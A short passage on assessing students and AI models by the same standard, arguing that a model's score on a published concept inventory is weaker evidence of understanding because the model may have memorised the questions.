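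Students and models should be judged by the same standard, with the same instructions, the same amount of practice and the same chance to say "I don't know". Assessors should consider carelessness as a possible explanation for either one's mistakes, and memorising as a possible explanation for either one's correct answers. The same score can still justify different conclusions. If a student and a model both get 28 out of 30 on the published inventory, the score is better evidence of the student's understanding than of the model's, because the student has probably never seen the questions. On 30 new questions that resemble nothing in print, their scores would be much closer in value as evidence.
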